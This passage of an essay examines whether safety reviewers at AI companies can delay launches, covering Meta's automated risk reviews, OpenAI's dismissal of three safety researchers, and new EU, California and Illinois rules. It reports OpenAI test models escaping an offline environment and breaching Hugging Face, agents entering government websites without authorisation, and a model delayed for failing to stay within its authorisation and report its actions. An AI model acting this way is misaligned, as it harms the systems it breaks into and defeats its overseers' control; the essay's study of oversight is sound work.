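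In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 members of its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). The executive in charge, Michel Protti, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate. Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) describes a process in which AI usually does the first pass and experts then check it for accuracy. This sounds like more human review than NPR's documents suggested, though Protti also wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He reports "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate and no number of launches that the experts delayed or changed. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that the company has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019 and has over 3,000 people working mainly on privacy. These figures don't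 show whether any of those people can overrule a product team.

How much an audit of the automated decisions would help depends on its size. Protti puts the number of reviews at tens of thousands a year. Suppose there are 20,000 and software decides 18,000 of them. If auditors recheck 300 of the automated decisions at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. That could still mean up to about 180 wrong decisions a year, some of them about products with hundreds of millions of users.

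It is also unclear how much the old reviews achieved. Meta's executives complained that reviews slowed launches, but a launch may be late because a reviewer found a danger or because the form sat in a queue. To compare the two systems fairly, Meta could ask experienced assessors to judge a random sample of projects without seeing the software's decisions, and then track which approved products caused problems.

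### A warning, a delay and three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. Months earlier, however, its executives had reportedly refused to slow down when staff warned them about testing. Within days of the delay, the company dismissed three safety researchers.

In July 2026, some models that OpenAI was still testing escaped from an offline test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the breach from 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months beforehand that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast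 so that the models could ship on time.

OpenAI later built new monitors and ran them on a replay of the incident, where they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This was an easier test than catching a new attack, because the people who built the monitors knew what had happened. Still, the result suggests that the two employees were right about the monitoring, and that OpenAI might have prevented the breach if those employees had been able to delay the tests.

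OpenAI did delay the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company announced the decision on 28 September and attributed it to concerns voiced by its researchers. In The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, says the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

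This is the best evidence in either case that internal concerns can stop a launch. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model to show. But the company was also under unusual outside pressure. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Without that pressure, the same concerns might not have delayed the model.

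That week OpenAI also dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

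Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. In the letter quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the three researchers warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

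Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. This helps to explain the company's position, since an employer can reasonably worry about work conversations that leave no record. But disappearing messages don't prove that anyone shared a secret, and the researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

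The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. The company may have a good reason that it cannot publish. But the dismissals could still discourage other staff from objecting, because colleagues who don't know the reason can't tell what they may safely do. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is critical of the company, treats those rules as an early test of whether OpenAI welcomes open discussion, since it would claim to do so either way.

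So far, the only evidence for the chilling effect is the researchers' account. OpenAI could test it with an anonymous staff survey, or by comparing how many concerns employees raised in the three months before the dismissals and the three months after. The comparison could mislead, because the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and the pause in training may also have changed how much employees had to object to.

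### What newer rules require

A company can publish a safety framework that sets tests and thresholds but give no one the power to enforce it. Some newer rules therefore also cover the people responsible for the framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 8 concerns the management of *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how developers should interpret it. They must assign four responsibilities:

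- *risk oversight*, which a committee of the board might exercise
- *risk ownership*, which might fall to the heads of research or product who manage the risks day to day
- *risk support and monitoring*, for example by a chief risk officer
- *risk assurance*, which means checking that the whole arrangement works, as an internal auditor would.

Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The computing power matters because nobody can test a model properly without running it at length. Because ownership is separate from monitoring and assurance, the executive who wants to launch is not the only person judging the danger.

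None of this amounts to a veto, since a developer could appoint a well-funded chief risk officer and still let the head of product launch over that officer's objections. The Commission's report provides a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities but analyses resources and culture in less depth.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell whoever uses it what they are doing about the report.

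SB 53 covers employees' reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and believes this was the real reason OpenAI dismissed him. SB 53 might protect those warnings if he gave them to managers and they concerned a catastrophic risk, but it probably wouldn't protect his messages to METR. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

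California has also sued OpenAI over the breach itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The suit relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, both much older than SB 53. These are allegations, but a trial could reveal internal messages showing who asked for the tests to slow down and who refused.

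Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask for every safety objection and find out what the company did about it, or could merely confirm that the reviews took place. Who chooses and pays the auditor will also matter, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed.

There is little evidence yet on the effect of these rules. The Illinois audits have not started, and the Commission's report interprets Commitment 8 but does not measure its effects. The OpenAI dismissals came about nine months after SB 53 took effect, so the law did not prevent that dispute, but nobody knows how many reprisals it has deterred, if any. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports under the law, which will at least show whether employees are using it.

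### How to recognise real authority

The clearest sign that reviewers can influence launches is a launch that executives wanted and reviewers delayed or changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a new model. Researchers first train and test it in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get access. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, with oversight from a board committee, but "may" leaves open which ones it examines.

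For each review, an outsider would want to know what the reviewers recommended, who made the final decision and what the company changed before moving the model to the next stage. Smaller changes count too, since a reviewer who gets a team to remove an agent's internet access may have done more good than one who delays a launch by two weeks without changing the product.

Even before a dispute arises, reporting lines indicate whether reviewers could win one. If the executive responsible for a launch also sets the reviewer's pay or can dissolve the reviewer's team, a formal right to object may give the reviewer little power. The standing of risk officers at banks seems to have mattered for similar reasons.

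OpenAI has reorganised its safety reviewers repeatedly. In July 2024 it reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The next head had also left the role by spring 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson said then that the company had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. In August 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, according to a Financial Times report that the Israeli newspaper Calcalist cites. A reviewer whose job may disappear in the next reorganisation has less reason to start a long argument with a product team. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described this difficulty. A strong central group might still have more influence than the old team did.

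Protection for people who object is harder to observe, because a company can always give another reason for a dismissal. A company could follow everyone who files a formal objection and compare them with similar colleagues. Suppose 40 employees object and eight leave within two years, while 10% of comparable staff leave over the same period. Four departures would be expected, and chance alone would produce eight or more about 4% of the time. Reprisals could explain the difference, but people who think their employer is reckless may also be more likely both to object and to resign. The company would therefore also need to compare pay and promotions among those who stayed.
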